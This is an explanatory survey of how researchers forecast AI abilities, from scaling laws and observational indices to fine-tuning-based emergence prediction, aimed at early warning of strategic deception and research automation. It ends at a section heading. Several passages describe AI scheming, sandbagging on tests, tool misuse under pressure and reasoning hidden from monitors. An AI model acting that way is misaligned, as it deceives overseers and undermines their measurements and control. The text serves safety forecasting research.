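# Observational scaling laws and early prediction of deception and research automation in AI

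## What does it mean to predict an ability before it appears?

Capability forecasting uses measurements of existing AI models to predict what later models will be able to do. Most of the work concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and acquire skills such as arithmetic, translation and programming in the process. Developers can forecast quite precisely how well their next model will predict text, but they have far more trouble forecasting which new tasks it will be able to do. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives two practical reasons to predict abilities before they appear. Policymakers need time to prepare for dangerous abilities such as deception, and developers must choose their data and designs before they can see which abilities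 result. Early warning would also be useful for the ability to automate AI research, since it could speed up the development of other abilities.

### Smooth loss, sudden scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

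Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model only learns to predict text. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the actual next token. Pretraining loss is the average of these errors, measured in nats, and lower is better. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5 percent. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to model size, data or compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) gives a common form for loss as L(C) = c/C^γ + h, where C is compute. The constant h is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and the rest of the loss shrinks by the same fraction each time compute grows by the same factor. Such curves have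 held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict than loss. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very few tokens depend on, say, three-digit subtraction, so a model can improve at almost everything else and still be very bad at subtraction. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) add to the difficulty by marking answers only as right or wrong, so a model that raises the probability of the right answer from one in a million to one in a hundred will still score about zero.

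*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave this pattern its usual name. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance (25 percent on a four-option test, about zero when the model must write the answer) up to some threshold of scale, then rise well above chance. That threshold, expressed as either scale or pretraining loss, is the emergence point. OpenAI's GPT-3 models (2020) scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute. The threshold therefore depends on how models are built as well as on the task, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

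On six emergent tasks, where scores stayed flat in small models and jumped in larger ones, the loss on the correct answers was already improving among the small models. This did not let researchers predict the scale at which scores would jump, and they still dispute how much of the jump is an artefact of all-or-nothing marking.

Recent evidence suggests that some of the suddenness is real. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a public suite of small models with copies saved throughout training, using ten runs per size that differed in their random starting point. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed tiny and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and some of the smallest models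 never made it. All ten runs learned the task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The jump coincided with the model learning which parts of the text to attend to, and transplanting that attention pattern into the copy saved just before the jump recovered most of the performance. Many abrupt gains at scattered times can add up to a smooth average, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence against them. If a forecaster has only one run per size, the apparent emergence point depends partly on luck.

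### Three forecasting problems

Different kinds of forecast are all called "predicting capabilities", so it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

Extrapolating a score that is already rising is the most tractable kind of prediction, because some models score above chance and give the forecaster a trend to extend. Scores have a floor and a ceiling, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve to the available models and extend it to larger ones. Snell and colleagues credit OpenAI with forecasts of this kind across a 1,000-fold gap in compute.

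Predicting the emergence point while every available model scores at chance is much harder. Those scores are equally compatible with a jump at twice the compute, a jump at a hundred times the compute, or no jump at all. They can also mislead, as with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed to beat chance on one version of the test, and its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective and suggested a different design. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later beat chance with more scale and no such redesign, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

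A forecast made from this position is a pre-emergence forecast. Snell and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method for making one was known, and proposed one based on fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. They measured scale by pretraining loss, because models of different sizes scored alike when their loss was the same, and counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point. They succeeded on two benchmarks using models with about a quarter of the compute of the first model to show the ability, and on two others using models with about half. The tolerance is fairly wide, since they estimate that 0.15 nats separates the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from a hypothetical version with 325 billion parameters.

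A prediction can also give the date when a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, will have the ability. Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that pace, a two-fold lead in compute gives about five months of warning, a four-fold lead about ten months, and a 1,000-fold lead a little over four years. These conversions are rough because they assume that the trend continues and ignore improvements in data and training methods, which can make an ability appear sooner.

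Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, avoided the conversion by forecasting directly from release dates. They reasoned that a release date stands in for both growing compute and improving methods, and developers no longer published compute figures for most frontier models. But the date when a model reaches a given score also depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or training. With a deliberately plain set of tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The best public setup built on the same model solved 62.2 percent. A forecast that a model will pass 50 percent by some date could therefore be right or wrong depending on the setup.

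### Capability and propensity

So far "ability" has meant capability, or what a model can do. Propensity is what a model tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws this distinction in much the same words. It matters here because a model may be able to deceive its developers without tending to do so, and a method that predicts capability may not predict propensity.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses different formulas for capabilities and propensities. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is the steepness of the curve and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. More ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescales the product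 so that it peaks at 1. Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and success requires it to lie in a band between b₁ and b₂. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The even chance has the highest expected value, at $15, but a model with too little risk aversion chooses the 1 percent chance and one with too much takes the $10.

There is no obvious way to predict a propensity by extrapolating a rising curve, because a propensity can change without the model getting larger. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) can push it in either direction. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models resort to dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safety propensity. OpenAI's o3 misused tools in only 2.2 percent of standard tests, but even among models with rates that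 low, misuse rose sharply under pressure, to rates of up to 59.3 percent.

Experiments can measure capability and propensity separately. *SchemeArena* (2026) studies scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the people in charge, by placing AI agents in simulated workplaces with tools and files. It counts voluntary scheming as propensity and successful scheming after guidance as capability. In practice, each can still affect the measurement of the other. For example, a model may deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Its capability score is then low because of a propensity, and any curve fitted to that score will be too low.

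### The abilities that deception and research need

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. This includes an invented citation, which may be only a side effect of training. Strategic deception is a narrower category, in which the model selects the misleading output because it serves an objective. According to the paper, this requires situational awareness, goal-directed behaviour and theory of mind. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) adds self-knowledge, long-term planning, persuasion and tool use to this list.

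Four of these prerequisites can be measured separately. Situational awareness is a model's understanding of its circumstances, such as whom it is dealing with and whether it is in training or in use. Evaluation awareness is the part of situational awareness that concerns tests. A model that cannot tell a test from real use cannot choose to behave well only when tested. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, which a model needs in order to deliberately create a false belief. The fourth is the ability to reason without writing the reasoning down. Many models work through problems in visible text, which developers can monitor. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) distinguishes scheming that is plain in such text from scheming in disguised wording and from scheming with no visible intermediate steps, which leaves developers no reasoning to monitor.

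All four are capabilities with innocent uses. A good tutor, for example, has to model what a pupil believes. A forecast of these capabilities would indicate when strategic deception becomes feasible, but whether a model then deceives anyone depends on its propensity to do so.

Research automation divides into three abilities. Implementation means turning a specified idea into working code and running it. Experiment design means choosing the comparison that would settle a question. Judgement means deciding which questions deserve the effort, which approaches are likely to work and whether a surprising result is real. Implementation is the easiest to score, because a computer can check whether code runs and how well it performs. A judgement about a research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. Developers' safety policies set thresholds for research automation as a whole, so a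 forecast of one ability may be little help in predicting when a model will cross them.

Tests have already shown the gap between knowing methods and judging prospects. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on scientific advances that came after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism from four options 79.2 percent of the time, but did no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen.

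### What counts as a good forecast

A forecast is more trustworthy if the forecasters stated it in advance, tested it on models they had not used to fit it, and knew how far ahead it reached in compute or time. It is also more trustworthy if it was more accurate than a simple baseline and its error bars matched its actual errors.

Researchers can test a formula on data it wasn't fitted to in several ways, some more demanding than others. In a holdout, they fit the formula to part of the data and compare its predictions with the rest. Ruan and colleagues fitted formulas to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and tested them on 30 models with more. A backtest is a holdout in which the formula is fitted to older data and tested on newer data. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted their formulas to the earliest group and predicted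 the second, then fitted them to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on.

In both cases, the researchers can already see the answers and may settle on a formula that happens to fit them. Preregistration prevents this because researchers publish the forecast before the outcome exists. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and that September checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

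Comparing forecasts with a simple baseline helps show whether impressive-looking results reflect any skill. On the yes-or-no questions about scientific advances, GPT-5.4 was right 49.1 percent of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57.03 percent of the time. Elaborate methods can also do worse than simpler ones. In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, predicting benchmark scores from compute by way of Elo ratings, which rank models by users' preferences, gave a typical error of 19.7 percentage points, against 11.9 for compute alone. An intermediate step did help when the prediction started from release dates. Using a capability index, a single number that summarises a model's general ability, reduced the error from 12.5 points to 8.2.

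Error bars are well calibrated if 90 percent intervals contain the outcome about nine times in ten. Pimpale and colleagues estimated theirs by bootstrapping, which means refitting the forecast to thousands of random resamples of the data. This method accounts for noise in the data but not for changes in how developers make progress, such as the growing use of compute when models answer questions. Pimpale and colleagues left that trend out and warned that their forecasts might be too conservative as a result.

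*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) meets the whole standard, though only on a tiny scale. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed and tried to predict when each would learn to copy repeated patterns. Tracking an internal component that forms earlier gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15 percent of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Howe then froze the prediction rule and applied it to models with new settings. Its 90 percent intervals contained the outcome in 10 of 10 runs in one trial and 9 of 10 in another.

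Howe also counted false alarms, using 33 runs designed so that the ability could never form. Tests on public models rarely allow this. Snell and colleagues validated their method on four benchmarks where larger models were already known to succeed, so the test could not measure how often the method predicts an ability that never appears. In an artificial language designed to make it fail, Howe's original rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not form, and only a version that combined two signals raised none. However, Howe's models had only two layers, and the approach requires a known internal precursor, which nobody has identified for strategic deception or research judgement.

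## How are forecasts fitted across many public model families?

A developer can fit a scaling law by training a series of models that differ only in scale. Outsiders can rarely afford this. Most public model families (models of different sizes that one developer trained with much the same recipe) have only three to five members, too few to trace a steep S-shaped curve. Pooling families would provide more data points, but families differ in how capable their models are at the same compute. Meta trained Llama 2 7B with 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and its older OPT-66B with 7.1 × 10²² FLOP, but Llama 2 7B solved 12.8 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, while OPT-66B solved 1.2 percent. A curve fitted to compute alone would predict similar scores for the two models.

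An observational scaling law replaces compute with a measure of ability derived from common benchmarks. Forecasters fit it to existing models, so they don't have to train new ones. Ruan and colleagues introduced the method, and most later work extends it or responds to its limits.

### From benchmark scores to a forecast

Ruan and colleagues first collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have been pretrained but not then trained to follow instructions. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), common sense, truthfulness, and working out what a pronoun refers to in several languages (XWinograd).

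Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so much of the information in the eight scores is redundant. Principal component analysis condenses the scores by finding the weighted sum that varies most across models, then the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first principal component, PC-1, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the top three explained about 97 percent. PC-1 is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, so it can serve as a capability index. PC-2 mainly reflects mathematics and coding, and PC-3 mainly reflects programming. These results depend on which models and benchmarks are included, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge.

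Within a family, the components rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S_m ≈ θ_f · log C_m + ν_f

Here S_m stands for model m's three component scores and C_m for its training compute. Family f's constants, θ_f and ν_f, describe how efficiently its recipe turns compute into ability. Within families, the line fitted PC-1 closely (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit) and PC-2 and PC-3 less closely.

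An S-shaped curve then connects ability to the downstream task, the task that the forecaster actually cares about:

Y_m ≈ (1 − h) + h · σ(β · S_m + α)

Y_m is the model's accuracy on the task, σ is the logistic function, and β · S_m is a weighted sum of the three components. The term 1 − h allows for a floor, such as the score from guessing, and its fitted value was usually zero. β and α are the same for every family, so all families share one curve from ability to task accuracy. This assumption lets a single fit use data from dozens of unrelated models.

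For readability, Ruan and colleagues converted ability back into compute. They fitted a straight line to the Llama 2 family, β · S_m + α = w · log C_m + b, and solved it for compute:

log C̄_m = (β · S_m + α − b) / w

The result, C̄_m, is the amount of compute a Llama 2 model would need to match model m on the task. The published formula for three-digit subtraction illustrates how large the correction can be. With OPT-66B's benchmark scores, it gives about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fourteenth of the compute Meta actually used, and a predicted accuracy below 1 percent. With Llama 2 7B's scores, it predicts about 80 percent accuracy.

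The weights in that formula are less reassuring. The largest by far is on XWinograd, the multilingual pronoun test, while Winogrande, an English pronoun test, has a negative weight. The formula relies on correlations that happened to hold among the models in the table, and it can hardly explain how models subtract. A different mix of training data could break those correlations.

### How well the forecasts did

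To test whether data from 47 weaker models could predict the performance of 30 stronger ones, Ruan and colleagues chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect on the arithmetic tasks, which made prediction trivial, so for these tasks the researchers lowered the compute cutoff to a quarter of its usual value and dropped GSM8K from the inputs. On all four tasks, predictions based on the three components were much more accurate than those based on training compute or model size.

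The fitted curves were steep but smooth. Ruan and colleagues argue that sudden jumps appeared in some earlier studies because those studies had about five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute. But a smooth curve across families, like a smooth loss curve, does not rule out the abrupt changes that Baherwani and colleagues found within single training runs.

For word unscrambling, the published formula is logit(Y) = 2.00 · log₁₀ C̄ − 6.11, with C̄ in units of 10²¹ FLOP. The logit, ln(Y / (1 − Y)), is the inverse of the logistic function. The formula gives an accuracy of about 9 percent at the compute of Llama 2 7B and 50 percent at about 13 times that compute. The fit depended on some training models already scoring slightly above chance, so it was not a pre-emergence forecast. Where very few models had risen above chance, as in Persian question answering, the confidence intervals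 could become wide. For transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the forecast predicted the general rise but not its shape. Ruan and colleagues suspect that their eight benchmarks did not cover the skills involved.

To predict how a new model will do on a hard task, the method uses that model's own scores on the simple benchmarks, so the model must already exist. Ruan and colleagues clarified this point two months after publishing. An evaluator could still use the method to decide which models are worth an expensive test, but a developer cannot rely on it alone for a warning before training begins.

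The same applies to their best-known result, that GPT-4's performance as an agent was predictable from models no stronger than GPT-3.5. The researchers used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a model to take many actions in a row. They held out the top tenth of models on each, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions were close, and programming scores contributed heavily to both. However, one or two held-out models are too few to show whether the method is good or was lucky. When the researchers held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low, which is more dangerous than too high if the aim is early warning.

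The preregistered predictions are stronger evidence. The formulas extrapolated well to the 20 later models from eight families and again predicted performance better than compute did. On GSM8K with plain prompting, the predictions were "a bit off" but followed the general trend. The researchers used the new models' measured scores on simple benchmarks as inputs, so they tested whether the shared curve held for new models, not whether anyone could foresee how capable those models would be.

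The GSM8K formulas also show how much elicitation matters. The fitted curve reaches 50 percent at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of Llama 2 compute with plain prompting, but at about 5 × 10²³ with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. A forecaster who had only the plain-prompting curve would have overestimated the compute required for this ability by a factor of more than 40.

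### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

Forecasting before training requires predicting the model's ability scores too. In principle, they can be predicted from compute with a fitted line, but each family has its own slope and starting point, and a new family may have only one small member. Using the same line for all families avoids this problem but ignores real differences between training recipes.

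Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, proposed a compromise. They assume that a few hidden skills drive all benchmark scores, and that each skill depends on the number of parameters s and training tokens t:

skill = a_f + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ log s · log t

The slopes β are the same for every family, and only the starting point a_f differs. One small model is enough to estimate a new family's starting point, and the shared slopes can then be used to forecast the performance of larger models. Treating parameters and tokens separately also avoids assuming that only their product, total compute, matters. In the fitted model, a skill that loads on mathematics and science questions depended mostly on model size, while a skill for common knowledge depended strongly on both model size and tokens.

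Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmarks by predicting the scores of a family's other models when only its smallest was included in the fit. It often beat the alternatives, including a version of Ruan and colleagues' method that predicted the components from compute. They also predicted Llama 3 70B's code completion performance without using any of its scores, with what they call "decent accuracy". They had so little data for AgentBench that they had to drop the separate starting points to avoid overfitting. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly combines hidden capabilities and differences between families in one statistical model.

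Sloth usually needs at least one model from the family it is forecasting. Its most accurate version also learns the shape of the final curve from data, and Maia Polo and colleagues warn that this curve may not extrapolate to a model unlike those in the training set. That warning roughly applies to a frontier developer that changes its recipe with each generation.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

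All these methods work best with a nearly complete table of scores. That is hard to get over long periods, because benchmarks wear out. GPT-2 and a current model have few informative tests in common: one would fail every hard benchmark and the other would ace every easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by borrowing from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Their model has the same form as the capability formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, with a whole benchmark in place of a single task:

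score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's ability (not its compute), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent.

Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores, using least squares with a small penalty on extreme values. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because the predicted scores stay the same if 5 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of these are doubled and the slopes are halved. They therefore fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The statistical model makes no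 assumption about compute or release dates, so dating a forecast requires a separate trend.

This statistical model underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer fitting procedure that produces a range of plausible values for each AI model instead of one best value. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Slopes vary a good deal between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

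### Why scores near zero say little about difficulty

Forecasting when models will master a new benchmark requires estimates of the benchmark's difficulty and slope. If every model so far scores zero, any sufficiently high difficulty fits the data. Scores slightly above zero make it possible to estimate the difficulty, but the estimate is very fragile.

Suppose that a model at index 130 scores 5 percent on a new benchmark and a model at 140 scores 20 percent. Taking logits turns the S-curve relating score to index into a straight line. The logit of 5 percent is −2.94 and that of 20 percent is −1.39, so the line rises by 1.56 over ten index points, a slope of 0.156. It reaches 50 percent, where the logit is 0, after another 1.39 / 0.156 ≈ 8.9 points, so the forecast is that a model at about 149 will score 50 percent. If the weaker model's true score was 3 percent instead of 5, the slope becomes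 0.209 and the forecast falls by only about two index points, to 147.

Now suppose the benchmark has 200 questions and the two models answer two and four correctly. The logits are −4.60 and −3.89, the slope is only 0.070, and the forecast 50 percent point is about 195. That forecast would be 168 if the weaker model had answered one question correctly instead of two, and 273 if it had answered three.

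| Score at index 130 | Score at index 140 | Fitted slope | Index for a score of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.156 | 149 |
| 3% | 20% | 0.209 | 147 |
| 1.5% | 2% | 0.029 | 273 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.070 | 195 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 0.140 | 168 |

A single question has moved the forecast down by 27 points or up by 78. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart. One question can matter this much because the logit changes fastest near zero. An error of one percentage point shifts the logit by about 0.04 when the score is 50 percent, but by about 1 when the score is 1 percent. The forecaster then divides by a slope estimated from the same unreliable scores. The error is also lopsided, which fits the warning by Ho and colleagues that their difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are probably too high. A forecaster who uses such estimates without correcting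 them will tend to expect abilities later than they arrive.

Real cases fall somewhere between these examples. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8 with 8 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and GPT-5 mini at 142.0 with 19 percent. These two models alone give a slope of about 0.32, which is 50 percent steeper than ARC-AGI's, and a 50 percent point of about 147. FrontierMath may separate models unusually sharply, but more likely the particular gap between these two models has distorted the estimate. Using many models reduces this kind of error, as long as some of them are past the flat part of the curve.

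Epoch AI also guards against uninformative scores. It currently includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9, and it replaces scores of exactly zero with 0.001. The first rule makes estimates of a model's ability more reliable, but it doesn't help with a new benchmark that every model fails.

### One general ability, or several?

The index describes each model with a single number, which Ho and colleagues know is a simplification. Their fit explained most of the variation in scores on benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found a second component, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness". Epoch AI warns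 in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the assumption in two ways and got different answers. The data came from a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard and covered 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, stand in for paid professional work or tasks with tools. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

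Zhu tested how many separate factors the scores contain. The standard method compares the table of scores with random data of the same shape and keeps a factor only if it explains more than chance would. Only one factor met this standard, and the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the leading one accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks share, close to the 72 percent that Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found on an older leaderboard.

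In the other test, Zhu checked whether more than one factor helps with prediction by hiding each economic benchmark in turn and predicting it from the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77.1 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 80.8 percent. The improvement is small, but its 95 percent interval excludes zero, and Zhu found a similar gain on the eight other benchmarks. The gain appeared only with linear prediction methods, which fitted best. With methods based on decision trees, the single average predicted better than three factors.

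A rough forecast therefore loses little by using a single number. However, the other eleven benchmarks still included three economic ones, and Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four at once, so the result is weaker evidence about predicting a whole area of ability that existing tests do not cover. The leading factor is also closely associated with release date (R² of about 0.5). Newer models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two abilities will look related in a sample that spans several years, even if a model built in an unusual way could be strong in one and weak in the other.

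Adding dimensions makes an index harder to fit. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, splits the index into four abilities, one of which covers long agentic tasks. It predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. However, the researchers had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of abilities. To get one answer, they had to add assumptions, for example that each new release in a family tends to improve on the last. Separate estimates of research skill or social reasoning would need much more data than anyone has published.

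### Do the fits last?

A formula fitted to last year's models is useful only if it also fits next year's. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this with thousands of open models. To estimate what the best developers achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute after all later training, they fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the curve was at 54 percent for a test of hard mathematics problems.

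They divided the models into four periods ending in June, September and December 2024 and March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. If the curve holds, 98 percent of the newer models should fall below it. The share was within two percentage points of this on four of six benchmarks, which covered knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. More newer models than expected scored above the curve on the mathematics benchmark and, to a lesser extent, on one for following instructions, most clearly in the earliest comparison.

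These results are weaker evidence of predictive power than they may seem. Each comparison looked only about three months ahead and stayed within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, so it tested stability over time, not extrapolation to larger models. The forecasts missed by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues also evaluated 2,400 more models, some released as late as March 2026. Nearly all of them still scored below the old curves, with mathematics again the main exception.

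For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on the mathematics benchmark rose from 3 percent to 94 percent between the start and end of the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Larger models kept their advantage in knowledge, while better training methods let small models catch up in mathematics. A forecast based on pretraining compute would have predicted the gains in mathematics far too late.

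Zhang and colleagues also repeated the principal component analysis. The top three components explained about 95 percent of the variation, much as before, but only the first rose clearly with compute. The separate reasoning and programming components that Ruan and colleagues used may therefore help describe an existing model but be much less useful for predicting a model's capabilities from its training budget.

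### Where deception and research automation would strain the assumptions

A forecast requires at least a task on which some models already score above chance. Implementation easily meets this requirement, and programming benchmarks are used directly in the capability measures. For research judgement and strategic deception, the forecaster must first find a test on which scores have begun to rise above chance.

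The simple benchmarks must also cover the skills the task needs. None of Ruan and colleagues' eight benchmarks measures situational awareness, or how well a model can reason without writing its reasoning down. The fit could still succeed if these abilities happened to rise with general capability. But the forecaster would be relying on a correlation among past models, and the misfit on phonetic transliteration is a small example of how that can fail.

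Forecasts of research automation are especially vulnerable to changes in training methods. Later training moved the curve fastest in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check much research engineering work, so the same methods may work there. Performance on agent tasks also depends more on elicitation than performance on question answering does. Ruan and colleagues tested only basic prompting and simple agent setups, and leave fine-tuning and heavier use of compute at answering time to future work. If AI speeds up AI research, it will also change the relationship between compute and ability that these forecasts extend.

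The assumption that scores measure ability may fail if a model is deceptive. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could lower the model's score on the target task, the simple benchmarks, or both, and the formulas have no term for it.

Nearly all these formulas add skills together, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. Strategic deception may not work that way, since even an excellent theory of mind cannot make up for a lack of evaluation awareness. If an attempt needs three abilities at once, and each is independently present half the time, it succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. If each is present 90 percent of the time, it succeeds 73 percent of the time. Success can therefore stay low while every ability improves, then rise quickly. Long research projects are similar, because one bad step can spoil the result. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried a version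 of its four-ability model in which a benchmark requires all its skills together, but the fit did not converge with the available data.

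## How can fine-tuning show where an ability will emerge?

An observational scaling law needs at least a few models that score above chance. When every model is still guessing, a forecaster can fine-tune them to get some above chance. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuned models start to score above chance on a task at a lower level of general ability than models that see only a few examples in their prompt (few-shot prompting). More fine-tuning data lowers that level further. If this decrease is regular, a forecaster can measure it at several amounts of data and extrapolate back to the few examples in a prompt, which predicts where the ability will emerge with few-shot prompting.

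### From fine-tuned scores to an emergence point

Snell and colleagues describe performance with a hinge function:

Perf = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score it would get by guessing. While L is above E, the max term is zero and the score stays at B. Once L falls below E, the score rises in a straight line of slope A, so E is the emergence point. Other researchers had fitted performance with smoother curves, but Snell and colleagues chose the hinge because its corner marks exactly where the rise starts, which mattered more to them than predicting scores beyond that point.

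Fine-tuned models follow the same shape, with the corner at a higher loss. At equal pretraining loss, the shift was the same for models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, which is why small models can be informative about large ones. The emergence law describes how the corner moves with D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

The constants k, a and C come from the fit. To forecast few-shot performance, the forecaster sets D to the number of examples in the prompt, which was between five and seven in the main tests.

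In an invented example with a = 1, the corner is at 2.20 nats after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and at 2.05 nats after 500. The natural logarithms of 10,000 and 500 are 9.21 and 6.21, so k = 0.15 / 3.00 ≈ 0.05 and C ≈ 1.74. For a prompt with 8 examples, E = 1.74 + 0.05 × 2.08 ≈ 1.84 nats. If the best current model has a loss of 1.95 nats, the ability should appear in prompted models once loss falls by about another 0.11 nats.

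The forecast depends heavily on a. The same two corners give a forecast of 1.94 nats if a = 2. If a = 3, they give 1.99 nats, and the ability should already have appeared. Measuring the corner at 100 examples would not help much, because the three curves differ there by only about 0.04 nats. The forecast therefore needs accurate results from the smallest data sets that still lift some model above chance. These often had a few hundred examples.

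E(D) has to be inferred from the noisy scores of particular models. Snell and colleagues therefore put the emergence law inside the hinge function and fitted all the constants together, giving more weight to results from small data sets. They could also include the weak models' few-shot scores, which are all near chance and so help rule out an emergence point that those models have already passed. Including them requires an extra constant, because fine-tuning raises the floor of the hinge as well as moving its corner. On GSM8K, for example, a model that learns only the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6 percent. Leaving out the extra constant made little difference to the forecasts.

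### How accurate were the predictions?

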